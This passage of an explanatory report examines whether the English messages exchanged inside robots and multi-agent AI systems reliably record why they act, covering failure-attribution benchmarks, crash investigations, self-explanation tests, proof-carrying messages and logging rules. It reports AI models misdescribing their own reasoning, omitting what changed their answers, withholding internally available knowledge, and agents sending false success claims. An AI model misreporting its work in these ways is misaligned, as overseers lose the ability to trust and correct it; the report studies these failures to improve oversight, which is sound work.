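On tasks that require memory, however, TacitVLA adds each subtask it writes to a list and uses the list for later movements. In one task, the robot had to press a button a certain number of times, and only the list, not the current image, contained the count. TacitVLA succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the version with no text. The English is therefore probably a real cause of what the robot does next in this task.

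### Checking a channel that people can't read

Vectors, like sentences, can have little effect on a model's answers. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that use vectors to reason about images. For every model and set of questions, at least one way of replacing the vectors with uninformative ones kept accuracy within about two percentage points of the original. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found the opposite on short step-by-step problems. Swapping in the internal state from a different problem early on changed the model's answer in 91% to 99% of cases, though late swaps had almost no effect.

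Both studies looked inside single models. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2027), which appeared in July 2026 ahead of its formal publication, sets out an audit for vectors that pass between two models. The auditor keeps the receiver and its prompt fixed and compares four conditions:

- the receiver gets no message;
- it gets the sender's message about the current question;
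- it gets the sender's message about a different question, of similar length;
- it gets a message that it generated itself with the same amount of computation.

The audit measures five things. The first is whether the message contains information about the sender, such as whether the sender's own answer was right. This doesn't show that the receiver uses the information. The second and third are whether the receiver's predictions change when the message is removed, and when it is replaced with a message about another question. The last two are how much the content about the current question improves accuracy, and how much more accurate the predictions are with the sender's message than with the receiver's own.

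The overall effect on accuracy then splits into two parts:

(current − none) = (other − none) + (current − other)

The first part on the right is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong question, and the second is the additional effect of the right content. Zhang and Emu applied this to two small language models, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Overall effect | Message about another question | Added by the right content |
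|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School maths | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the channel has little net effect because two opposite effects nearly cancel. A message about the wrong question did harm, and the right content made up for most of it. In the third row, more than half of the channel's large gain remained even when the message was about a different question. The samples were small (40 to 100 questions per row), and the figures for the larger model are particularly uncertain.

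The right content doesn't always have to come from a separate sender. On school maths, the smaller model did about as well with a message it had written itself.

These were language models working on maths, but a robot developer could use the same method. In the earlier tomato and cup example, the developer would save the planner's vector from a run with "pick up the cup", insert it into a run with "pick up the tomato", keep the images the same, and see which object the arm reached for. With Helix, the developer would have to save vectors during the run, because the planner keeps updating a single vector in shared memory. Even then, an audit would show what the channel generally does, but wouldn't translate any particular vector into a reason.

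### Does the exchange need to be readable, or only the proposal?

Some researchers think unreadable exchanges are acceptable in some parts of a system. Eric Drexler, who has written on AI safety at Oxford, argues for what he calls open agencies, in which people divide a large task among AI systems that plan, evaluate and carry out the work under human guidance, instead of relying on one opaque agent. In an online comment, Drexler agrees that messages in human language aren't necessarily understandable to humans, and he sees strong advantages in replacing words with richer vectors. He thinks other AI systems could learn to explain those vectors, but that it would be unwise to depend on this. He mainly argues that people need to understand the proposals for action more than the process that produced them. Proposals have to specify concrete actions, which makes them at least partly understandable,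 and evaluators can favour those whose explanations survive scrutiny.

The argument works well for the London suitcase. Before the robot packs anything, its owner could read a list of clothes and remove the heavy coat. It wouldn't matter whether the models had drawn up the list in English or in vectors.

The pan of soup is a harder case. "Put the pan in the sink" is a clear proposal, and an evaluator who had also read the false caption would approve it. Drexler would presumably answer that scrutiny includes checking the explanation, so the evaluator should look at the pan. That would help if the evaluator had its own view of the pan and didn't rely on the same caption. Results from Batra and colleagues suggest that having several evaluators discuss the proposal may add little to the judgment of one.

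A robot also acts too quickly for anyone to approve each movement. A person could read "walk to the dishwasher and open it" in advance, but not the thousands of commands that follow. In Helix 02, the controller receives vectors, so the person would be approving a sentence that the controller never gets. For Drexler's argument to hold, the readable proposal must determine the action, or at least something must stop the robot when its movements depart from the proposal.

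The proposal needn't be in English. Fast-ThinkAct's planner also predicts five points along the path the gripper should follow, and a developer can draw them on the camera image. Anyone could then see if the gripper was heading for the wrong bowl. The points come from the same internal states that guide the controller, so they are probably better evidence of the coming movement than the English translation of the model's reasoning.

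Drexler asks whether people should let an action go ahead, which is a different question from why a system chose it. A readable proposal could let someone stop a robot from opening the wrong cupboard, even if the reason for choosing that cupboard existed only in the vectors.

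## Can the cause of a failure be found from the message log, or by asking the robot?

When a robot tips hot soup into the sink, its owner can search the message log for the module and the step that caused the failure. Engineers call this *failure attribution*. Most research on it uses teams of language-model agents that search the web or write code together. Their logs resemble a robot's because each agent writes text that the others read. But these agents have no cameras or motors, so their logs record far more of what they do, which probably makes their failures easier to trace than a robot's.

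### Two meanings of "the step that caused it"

Suppose the soup robot also has a checking module, which must look at an object before the arm lifts it. The log contains three messages:

1. Captioning model: "The pan on the stove is empty."
2. Planner: "Put the pan in the sink."
3. Checker: "Clear to lift."

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as one whose correction would have rescued the task. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and call the resulting run τ′. The error at *t* is decisive if:

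*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the soup case, the earliest is the caption, because the planner would presumably have sent a different instruction if it had received "The pan is full of soup".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which every possible continuation after step *t* fails

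By this definition, the decisive step is "Clear to lift", and the checker is responsible. The caption isn't the decisive step because the checker could still have saved the soup after it.

Two investigators could therefore agree on everything that happened and still blame different modules. An engineer would probably want to fix both. But if one company made the captioning model and another made the checker, the choice of definition could decide who pays for the damage.

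Nobody can apply either definition from the log alone, because both depend on runs that never happened. To test the caption, someone would have to set up the kitchen again and rerun the robot with a correct one. Inevitability is even harder to establish because language models can respond differently each time, so a few failed reruns can't prove that every continuation would have failed. In practice, experts read the log and make a judgment.

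The formal wording of the first definition is also a problem, because it has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, even a harmless one, since all later mistakes would be corrected too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a cleaner definition, which corrects one step and lets the rest of the run continue from there.

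### How often models find the right step

The 2025 study also introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgments.

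The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to do the same job in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that a step contains a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

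The figures below are averages over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log at once, it was good at judging who was to blame but worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. A planner that sends an instruction every eight seconds, like the one in Hu and colleagues' simulated robot, would send 93 instructions in just over 12 minutes.

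Newer models do much better than GPT-4o, which is now very old. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the step-by-step method with current models on part of Who&When. On the shorter logs, which average nine steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time. On the longer ones, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best but still found it only 39.3% of the time, compared with 7% to 9% for GPT-4o on the full set. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer logs. The percentages imply only 28 of these logs, so the ranking of the models means little.

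Training a model for the task helps further. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, built a model that judges each step together with the steps around it and the record of the agent that took it. On another benchmark, it identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, found the right step 32.7% of the time. The specialised model was trained on failures whose causes people or software had already identified, and a robot developer would need a similar collection for their own robot.

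These methods are more reliable for finding a system's weakest part than for explaining a single failure. In one group of Who&When logs, all three GPT-4o methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite making many mistakes on individual logs. A company with a thousand robot logs could probably use such methods to learn, for example, that its captioning model needs work.

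### What messages alone leave out

Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to each step, including the prompt, the earlier messages the agent could see and any data that tools returned. The benchmark also includes a description of each system and software for rerunning it.

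To measure how useful this information is, they gave an AI agent different parts of it. The agent could search the records before deciding on a cause and also had the correct answer to the original task.

| What the agent could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
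| All three | 66% | 30% |
| All three, with the chance to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The full record nearly doubled the share of steps that the agent identified correctly. Inputs and the system description seem to be most useful together, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether an agent did its job without knowing both what the job was and what the agent had to work with. Rerunning steps added surprisingly little, although it is the most direct way to apply either definition. The agent reran only the steps it already suspected, so a rerun could rule out a wrong step but could not find the right one if the agent had missed it.

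A robot's message log falls somewhere between the first and third rows. If a planner receives only a caption, the log includes that caption and therefore most of the planner's input. But the log may leave out the planner's standing instructions, its memory of earlier steps and any images it received. For example, someone reading the messages from OpenMind's dog would struggle to understand why it wanted to sniff people unless they also saw the prompt telling it to behave like a dog.

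Early mistakes are especially hard to trace. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the models found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of a run, but 8% of the time when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues think this is because a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. If a robot wrongly stored "the drawer is empty" in the morning, the mistake might not show until it failed to find the scissors in the afternoon.

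People don't always agree on the answer either. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled the failures separately, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people all chose the same failure point in 396 of 536 cases, or 73.9%. A model's answer may therefore sometimes be reasonable even when it differs from the official one.

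### Sorting failures by kind

Investigators may also want to know what kind of mistake caused a failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read logs from seven popular agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups: flaws in system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

The most relevant type is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which made up 13.2% of the failures. If a planner writes in its reasoning that the cup is on the left but writes an instruction for the right-hand cupboard, anyone who has both texts can spot the contradiction. But this type covers only visible mismatches, so it leaves out cases where the reasoning matches the action but didn't lead to it.

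Three people agreed on the labels with a score of 0.88 on the same kind of scale. They labeled just 15 logs and reached that score after several rounds of discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions, so it measures how well people agree once they have worked out the rules together. Agreement was 0.79 on systems that hadn't been part of this process, and 0.77 between people and a language model that applied the labels. *Repair or Resample?* used people's first independent judgments, and agreement on the exact set of failure categories was only 0.57. The categories were different, but a developer's staff who haven't trained together would probably score closer to 0.57.

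In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models were asked to label failures from whole debates between agents. They could sometimes recognise broad categories, but struggled to tell whether a later message had really repaired an earlier mistake. In the soup example, this would mean telling whether the checker looked at the pan or just repeated the caption.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives a simple rule for the common case in which a system keeps repeating itself. The planner is responsible if it sends essentially the same command despite repeated errors, and the controller, the module that carries out the commands, is responsible if it keeps failing while the planner tries sensible alternatives. Suppose a robot fails to grasp a cup five times. If the planner sent "pick up the cup" each time, that would point to the planner. If it sent "pick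 it up by the handle" and then "pick it up from above", that would point to the controller. The rule assumes that the controller tried to follow the new instructions, but controllers often ignore details about how to grasp something.

### What one robot's log revealed

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose log contains much more than messages. The robot, Mobipick, has an arm on a moving base and fetches tools from three tables. Its planner is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, which uses a small set of software tools to write down its reasoning, request a list of facts about the scene, check for unexpected events or order one action, such as "navigate" or "place". Each action returns a short report of success or failure.

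Some failures can be found from the order of actions in the log, without trusting anything the planner wrote about itself. The planner's instructions required it to check for free space before putting something down, but it sometimes ordered a placement without first looking at the table. Another time, it put down a box based on a check it had made much earlier. That placement succeeded because the table still had plenty of room.

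Sometimes the planner described how to do a task but never moved the robot. Lima and colleagues added a second model that reads the log and prompts the planner to continue if it has only described the task. This check again compares the planner's descriptions with the commands it issued.

The reason for an action was harder to establish. When someone asked for "any tool I can use to screw with", the planner chose a screwdriver over a power drill, although its prompt described the screwdriver as harder to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. Lima and colleagues attribute the choice to a common-sense preference for the lighter tool. They may well be right, but they don't describe testing this, for example by changing the tools' weights in the prompt and checking whether the choice changed.

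In another run, the robot was grasping a bottle of bleach when a cable on its arm pulled too tight and triggered the emergency stop. The planner's description of the scene included where the objects were and how the arm was positioned. An event message could have recorded the stop, but someone would probably have needed to look at the arm to find out about the cable.

These observations all come from demonstrations, and Lima and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred. The observations are therefore more useful as examples of what a detailed log can reveal than as evidence of how often it does.

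### When every module reports success

The failures in Li, Kang and colleagues' *DeepInsight II* (2026) are more troubling for anyone who relies on messages. The XPENG Robotics team had a robot find and greet a person, work out which vehicle they were asking about, move to a good position and present the vehicle. Different modules handled different stages. In simulation, 10 of 20 attempts failed, and in six of those, the modules on both sides of the failed handover had reported success.

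One cause was that the modules had different conditions for success. The navigation module finished when the robot reached the right place, whichever way it was facing, but the greeting module needed the robot to face the person. In a separate test, 8 of 10 greetings failed until the team made facing the person a condition for finishing navigation. Before that, "navigation succeeded" was true by the navigation module's standard, so a search of the log for false messages would have found nothing wrong.

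Presenting the vehicle failed for a different reason. The robot had to stand in an area only 30 centimetres wide, but the smallest step it could take was 20 centimetres, so it often stopped just outside. No change to the messages would have fixed this, because the robot needed to be able to take smaller steps.

To find such causes, Li and colleagues' software compares what each module reported with a separate reconstruction of what happened, based on the robot's position, controller signals and video. If there isn't enough evidence, it gives no answer. The team also tried this on a real robot. Three of eight attempts failed or only partly succeeded, and the software's explanation matched people's judgment in two of those three. In one failure, both modules had again reported success, but the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted by up to 20 centimetres, which left it too little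 room to correct its position.

Other teams also use more than the messages to diagnose failures. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that its reviewers used video, the planner's history, the robot's recorded states and the simulator's data about objects. In *NovaPlan* (2026), the researchers stored the intermediate output of every module and attributed each failure to the first one whose output the next couldn't use. The modules that failed most often were the one that tracks objects in three dimensions (20.0%) and the one that estimates distances from images (12.9%), both of which produce numbers. The module that reasons about how to recover from a mistake had no failures, so a log of the robot's language would have recorded one of its most reliable parts.

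### Which records settle the cause of a real crash?

Official investigators have mostly examined cars. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished investigating two fatal crashes in which a Ford using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary vehicles on a highway. According to the NTSB, data from the car in the San Antonio crash showed that BlueCruise was on. The agency's final report (NTSB, 2026) adds that the recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system in the last moments before either crash.

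These records rule out several explanations, such as a driver who braked too late or a system that swerved the wrong way, but they don't show why the driver failed to react. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, which a record of braking and steering couldn't have shown. The NTSB also criticised the lack of any federal requirement for such cars to record data.

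A crash in Texas in June 2026 shows the risk of relying on someone's account. A Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told the authorities that he had been using automation, Bloomberg News reported in *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. The NTSB's preliminary finding was that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. His statement may have been true, since he could only override a system that was on, but it left out the most important detail, that he had pressed the accelerator.

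The closest case to a robot's messages is a question that a Waymo car sent in English to a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The two messages and their timing suggest that the car waited for an answer, got a wrong one and acted on it. But the messages alone give no reason to think that "No" was wrong. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the evidence for that was video, together with the finding that the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

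The messages also can't show whether the car would have stayed put if the answer had been "Yes". Waymo could test this by replaying the recording with the other answer. Austin's school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, which is some reason to look for causes beyond one assistant's mistake. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the problem, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB had published only preliminary findings on the Austin case by March.

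### Asking the dog why it turned

An owner could ask the robot instead of searching the records. Zhong and colleagues did this when OpenMind's robot dog turned towards obstacles, and the model's reply was that it wanted to smell them.

Zhong and colleagues' question began "when there is a dangerous object", so it was about what the dog does in general, not about a particular turn. They don't mention giving the model any record of what it had received or decided at the time. The model could have produced its answer from the question and the dog prompt alone.

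The fix is consistent with the answer but does not confirm it. If the model had been turning towards things to sniff them, adding that a nearby human looked scared should work, because a friendly dog would leave a frightened person alone. The extra context should also help if the model had misread the bare numbers.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Call the sniffing explanation *S*, the explanation that the model misread the numbers *N*, and the success of the fix *F*:

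P(*S* | *F*) / P(*N* | *F*) = [P(*F* | *S*) / P(*F* | *N*)] × [P(*S*) / P(*N*)]

The fix's success changes the odds between the two explanations only if the fix was more likely to work under one than the other. Suppose it had a 90% chance of working if the dog wanted to sniff, and an 80% chance if the model had misread the numbers. Its success would then multiply the odds in favour of sniffing by only 1.125, so someone who started at 50% would move to about 53%.

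The fix also changed several things at once. It replaced a number with a sentence and an object with a person, and it made that person frightened. A laser scanner can't detect fear, so in normal use that detail would have to come from the camera, or the software would be adding it without evidence. If the software described every chair as a frightened human, the dog would avoid chairs because of a false message.

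Better tests would change one thing and leave the rest alone, and the two explanations would have to predict different results.

| Change | If the dog turned to sniff | If the model misread the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the dog prompt with a plain robot prompt | It stops turning towards obstacles | It still turns towards them |
| Keep the dog prompt, but write "there is a chair 32 centimetres to your left" | It still turns towards the chair | It avoids the chair |
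| Keep the dog prompt and the numbers, but add that it has already smelled this object | It stops turning towards it | It still turns towards it |

The team would need to run each version many times, because the model's output varied even when its input didn't. They should also put the obstacle on the right in half the runs, in case the dog just tended to turn left. Both explanations could be partly true, since the dog prompt might have made the model worse at interpreting numbers.

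The team could check the answer by asking the model about something that never happened. For example, they could take a run in which the dog turned towards an object and ask why it had backed away. If the model replied that the object smelled bad, its explanations would fit whatever question it was asked, and we would learn very little from the original answer.

The robot's answer still drew the team's attention to the dog prompt, and they came up with a fix that apparently worked. A suggestion from a colleague who knew nothing about the robot might have been just as useful.

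### Can a model report on its own processing?

There is good evidence that language models often describe inaccurately how they reach their outputs, which is a reason to trust the dog's answer less. In the work that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had done an addition by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one, and models in the planted-hint tests often left out what had changed their answers.

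Zheng and colleagues found another gap between what a model writes and what happens inside it. They gave seven small models logs of failed tasks and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained a *linear probe*, a very simple program, to predict the right answer from the numbers inside a model. The largest model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in 12.7% of the shorter logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. In the longer logs, the model never named the right step, while the probe found it in 28.6%.

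Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". That name may be too strong, because they trained the probe on logs with the correct step marked. The probe could have learned to solve part of the problem itself, for example by picking up where mistakes usually occur in a log.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. The team found parts of each model that tended to focus on the failing step, and strengthened their influence on the model's answer. Qwen 7B's accuracy on the shorter logs rose to 30.2%, compared with 14.3% for the best way of simply asking. So at least some of the information was already in the model in a usable form, but it didn't normally affect the answer. The team did need marked examples to find those parts, though.

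This experiment was about other systems' mistakes, so it didn't directly test whether a model can explain its own. But a planner explaining a failure would face much the same task, except that it would be one of the agents in the log. Its answer could leave out something that its internal state contained. Larger models might do this less, but the team couldn't check the leading commercial ones because the probe needs access to a model's internal numbers.

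Robots' statements about themselves can also be wrong in simpler ways. When Lima and colleagues asked a simulated farm robot running their software to do a somersault, it correctly refused, but then offered to perform driving patterns that it couldn't do either.

Lima and colleagues try to prevent false explanations by having the robot's software send the planner a specific reason when an action fails, such as a position that the arm can't reach. Without this, they warn, the model "may confabulate plausible but incorrect causes". They don't measure how much the reports help, but the reasoning is sound. If a gripper closes too loosely and the planner receives only "failed", it can only guess when asked "why did you drop the tomato?", whereas the message "grip force too low" would let it answer correctly. But the investigator could then find the same words in the log, with the time they arrived,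 and wouldn't need to ask.

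## How can messages be made more reliable records?

A specific message like "grip force too low" improves a log without changing how the robot works. Developers can also change the design so that messages have more influence on the movement, or collect evidence for checking the messages afterwards. Training for consistency between messages and movements reduces contradictions, as does rejecting movements that don't match their messages, but a log without contradictions can still leave out what caused a movement.

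### Limiting what the controller knows

The simplest way to narrow a bypass is to give the controller less information. In OpenMind's early robot dog, the movement module received only a command word, so the logged words determined which motions ran.

This works because "turn left" can be a ready-made motion. Picking up a tomato takes a different motion each time, because the tomato is in a different place. The planner could send the tomato's coordinates, but a controller with no camera would close its gripper on nothing if the tomato rolled a few centimetres. It also couldn't recover from dropping something until the planner sent a new instruction, which could take eight seconds in Hu and colleagues' simulated robot.

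A less drastic option is to withhold only the information the controller would need to make the planner's decision itself. Many layered robots already withhold the user's request from the controller, so the request affects the robot's movement only through the planner's instruction. Developers could try something similar with images. If the planner sent "pick up the cup", software could replace every other object in the controller's image with a plain grey shape. The controller could still steer around a wine glass, but it would be less likely to repeat a movement from its training, such as picking up the tomato.

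The masking software would then be another possible source of error. If it left the tomato visible instead of the cup, the robot might pick up the tomato even though the log contained "pick up the cup", so the developer would have to store the masked images too. The controller would also need training on masked images, and it would have less information to work with. For example, it couldn't tell that the grey shape beside the cup was a lit candle. Masking also wouldn't affect the planner, which could still choose the cup for a reason missing from its messages.

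### Training controllers to follow detailed instructions

Developers can also leave the controller's camera alone and train it to respond to a wider range of messages. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, did this with six styles of command:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot";
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot";
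- basic motions, such as "move left";
- a path for the gripper, given as a list of positions in the camera image;
- a single position, as in "pick up the object at [x, y]";
- combinations of these.

The training data came from recordings of a real robot arm, which included about 38,000 task descriptions. Software tracked the objects and the gripper in each recording, and Gemini used this information to write nearly two million commands. In training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual task description.

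To test how well such commands could steer the arm, the team had a person act as the planner and send a new command no more than once every two seconds. The robot succeeded at nearly 100% of the tasks. Each style of command, used alone, also worked better than the task descriptions that ordinary controllers receive.

The team then replaced the person with a planner they had trained to write some reasoning and then a command. The figures below are success rates on a real robot, and all the systems were built on the same VLA.

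| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, given the task | 50.5% |
| One model that writes reasoning before it moves | 77.5% |
| Planner without reasoning, steerable controller | 66.7% |
| Planner with reasoning, steerable controller | 84.6% |

The small lead over the single reasoning model could be due to chance. A second experiment, with Gemini 3.0 as the planner and longer tasks, is more informative about messages. The robot completed 84% of the steps when the planner could use several styles of command, compared with 64% when it could send only subtasks. For example, when the planner sent the subtask "grasp the screw", the controller repeatedly grasped something else. The planner could detect the mistake, but no subtask it sent would correct it. Sending a position or a motion gave it another way to direct the arm.

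The same planner completed 78% of the steps when it wrote no reasoning, so it could choose useful commands without the explanations that a log would normally include. The trained planner in the earlier experiment learned from explanations that Gemini wrote to fit subtasks already in the recording, so its reasoning has the same weakness as the justifications in Foutter and colleagues' training data.

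Detailed commands don't stop the controller from using camera information that isn't in the messages, either. When the team sent "move left", the arm typically moved left and down towards something it could grasp. If it was already holding something, it might move left and up towards a container. This made the robot more capable, but a log containing "move left" wouldn't show that the camera image had determined which object the arm reached for. Sometimes the controller didn't follow a correct command and instead picked up the object it had just put down.

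Chen and colleagues measured success but did not measure how often the controller would follow a different command in the same scene. They also warn that the method needs varied recordings and that LIBERO's are too narrow. This fits the inequality in *APT*. Ten descriptions of the same movement give a controller more words to learn, but it can ignore them all if the image already determines the movement.

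More precise messages can also be harder to read. "Close the gripper at [126, 64]" is an exact instruction, but a reader would need the matching image to tell what the robot was meant to grasp.

### Attaching evidence to a claim

A controller that follows its messages closely will also follow false ones. A planner that receives "the drawer is empty" may have no way to check it. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages as a remedy for software agents. A claim in such a message comes with signed records of the events behind it.

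Suppose one agent wants to claim that a program has passed its tests. The process works as follows:

1. The agent asks to run the tests. A separate program, the signer, records the request in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. Another program, the executor, runs the tests and reports the result directly to the signer, which adds it to the log.
3. The signer computes a short code, called a hash, from each record. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains, and signs that. Changing any record would change the final hash.
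4. The agent writes its message and attaches the relevant records, with the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. The signer signs the whole message.
5. The receiver recomputes the final hash, checks the signatures and compares the records with the claim. It marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The attachment stays small because each extra hash doubles the number of records the log can hold. For a log of *n* records, the attachment needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so 20 are enough for a million records.

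If the agent ran the tests itself and reported success, the signer would record the report, but the receiver would mark the claim as unproven. A signature on the agent's report shows that the agent made it, not that it is true.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. A receiver using an ordinary agent protocol without such checks would accept all 712. With proof-carrying messages, the receiver rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten relied on outdated evidence, such as a record of passing tests from before a code change made them fail. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the false messages, so other people might find false messages that get through more often.

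A robot's gripper could send its force readings directly to the signer, so that the message "I am holding the cup" would include a reading the planner couldn't have made up. This would be most useful for progress reports. But the executor must check whether the action succeeded. Google's sample robot returns "success" whatever happens, so signing its response would authenticate the report even when the action had failed.

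Scene descriptions are harder to prove. A signed record could show that the captioning model received a particular image and produced "the pan on the stove is empty", but not that the pan was empty. A robot that looked in a drawer in the morning and still reports it as empty in the afternoon would present the same problem as the ten accepted messages. Ghosh recommends that receivers reject evidence above a certain age. A planned version would include every record between the event and the message, so that a sender couldn't leave out a more recent one.

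### Why a proof of an event isn't a proof of a reason

The signer can record a tool call because the call happens outside the model, where another program can observe it. The records contain the call but not the choice to make it, which happens inside the model.

In the London suitcase example, a signed record could prove that the planner fetched a forecast of rain, rather than inventing one, before it sent "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". But the planner might have sent the same message for any trip to London, whatever the forecast. Ghosh therefore lists an agent's intentions among the things the protocol doesn't make trustworthy.

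Attached records can't prove that something didn't happen, because the sender chooses which ones to attach. A robot could use them to prove that it detected a person at noon, but not that nobody was in front of it at 12:01.

The overhead is modest for most software. A message with one claim and its proof is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without the proof, and takes about a millisecond to check. The sender has to wait about a second for the signed records. A robot shouldn't wait that long to send "stop", so a developer would have to send urgent messages first and add the evidence later. Everyone would also have to trust the signer, because whoever controlled it could forge any record.

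Another approach checks the evidence for a model's reasoning before the model acts. Yuan and colleagues built software that looks for unsupported steps, rewrites only those and repeats the check until it finds no more. With a small Llama model, it raised the share of exact answers on one set of questions from 38.3% to 43.7%, about the same as having several copies of the model debate (43.1%). A robot developer who used it should store the original reasoning as well as the corrected version, because the corrected version alone would not show the model's original mistake.

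### Storing the rest of the record

An investigator needs a good deal that isn't in English.

| What to store | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor data | Whether a description was true |
| Each model's full input, including its prompt, memory and images | What the model had to work with |
| Model versions, settings and random seeds | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
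| Motor commands and the measured movement | Whether the robot moved as the controller ordered |

Full inputs and a description of the system made failures easier to trace in the TraceElephant experiments. Adding both to a robot's records would probably help at least as much, since a robot's messages leave out more than the messages in those experiments did.

All of this needs to be timed by one clock. Suppose the clock on the planner's computer runs half a second ahead of the clock on the computer that controls the arm. The planner sends "stop" at 10.0 seconds but logs it as 10.5, and the arm begins to stop at 10.2. In the combined log, the arm appears to begin stopping 0.3 seconds before the instruction, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that something else stopped it. Developers need to synchronise the computers' clocks and record when each camera captured an image, not just when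 a model received it.

Video would take up most of the storage. At five megabits a second, one camera produces about 2.3 gigabytes an hour. Commands for 30 joints, sent 200 times a second at four bytes each, take up about 86 megabytes an hour, and the English messages would take up far less. A developer could delete old video unless something went wrong, but this might remove the image behind a false message sent hours earlier. Keeping only the images that the models received with each message would take less space, though in a home even those could show a lot that residents wouldn't want stored.

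A complete record shows what information the planner could have used, but not which parts changed its decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, but the requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these logs, which are to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

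These provisions concern events and don't require a system to record its reasons in English, or any such record to be faithful. Engineers can meet much of the duty with ordinary methods. For example, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each use of a model and tracking the data and training run behind each version.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and versions aren't enough when people and AI share a task. Many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs may miss. In the case of the Waymo car and the school bus, for example, it would help to know what the remote assistant could see when answering "No".

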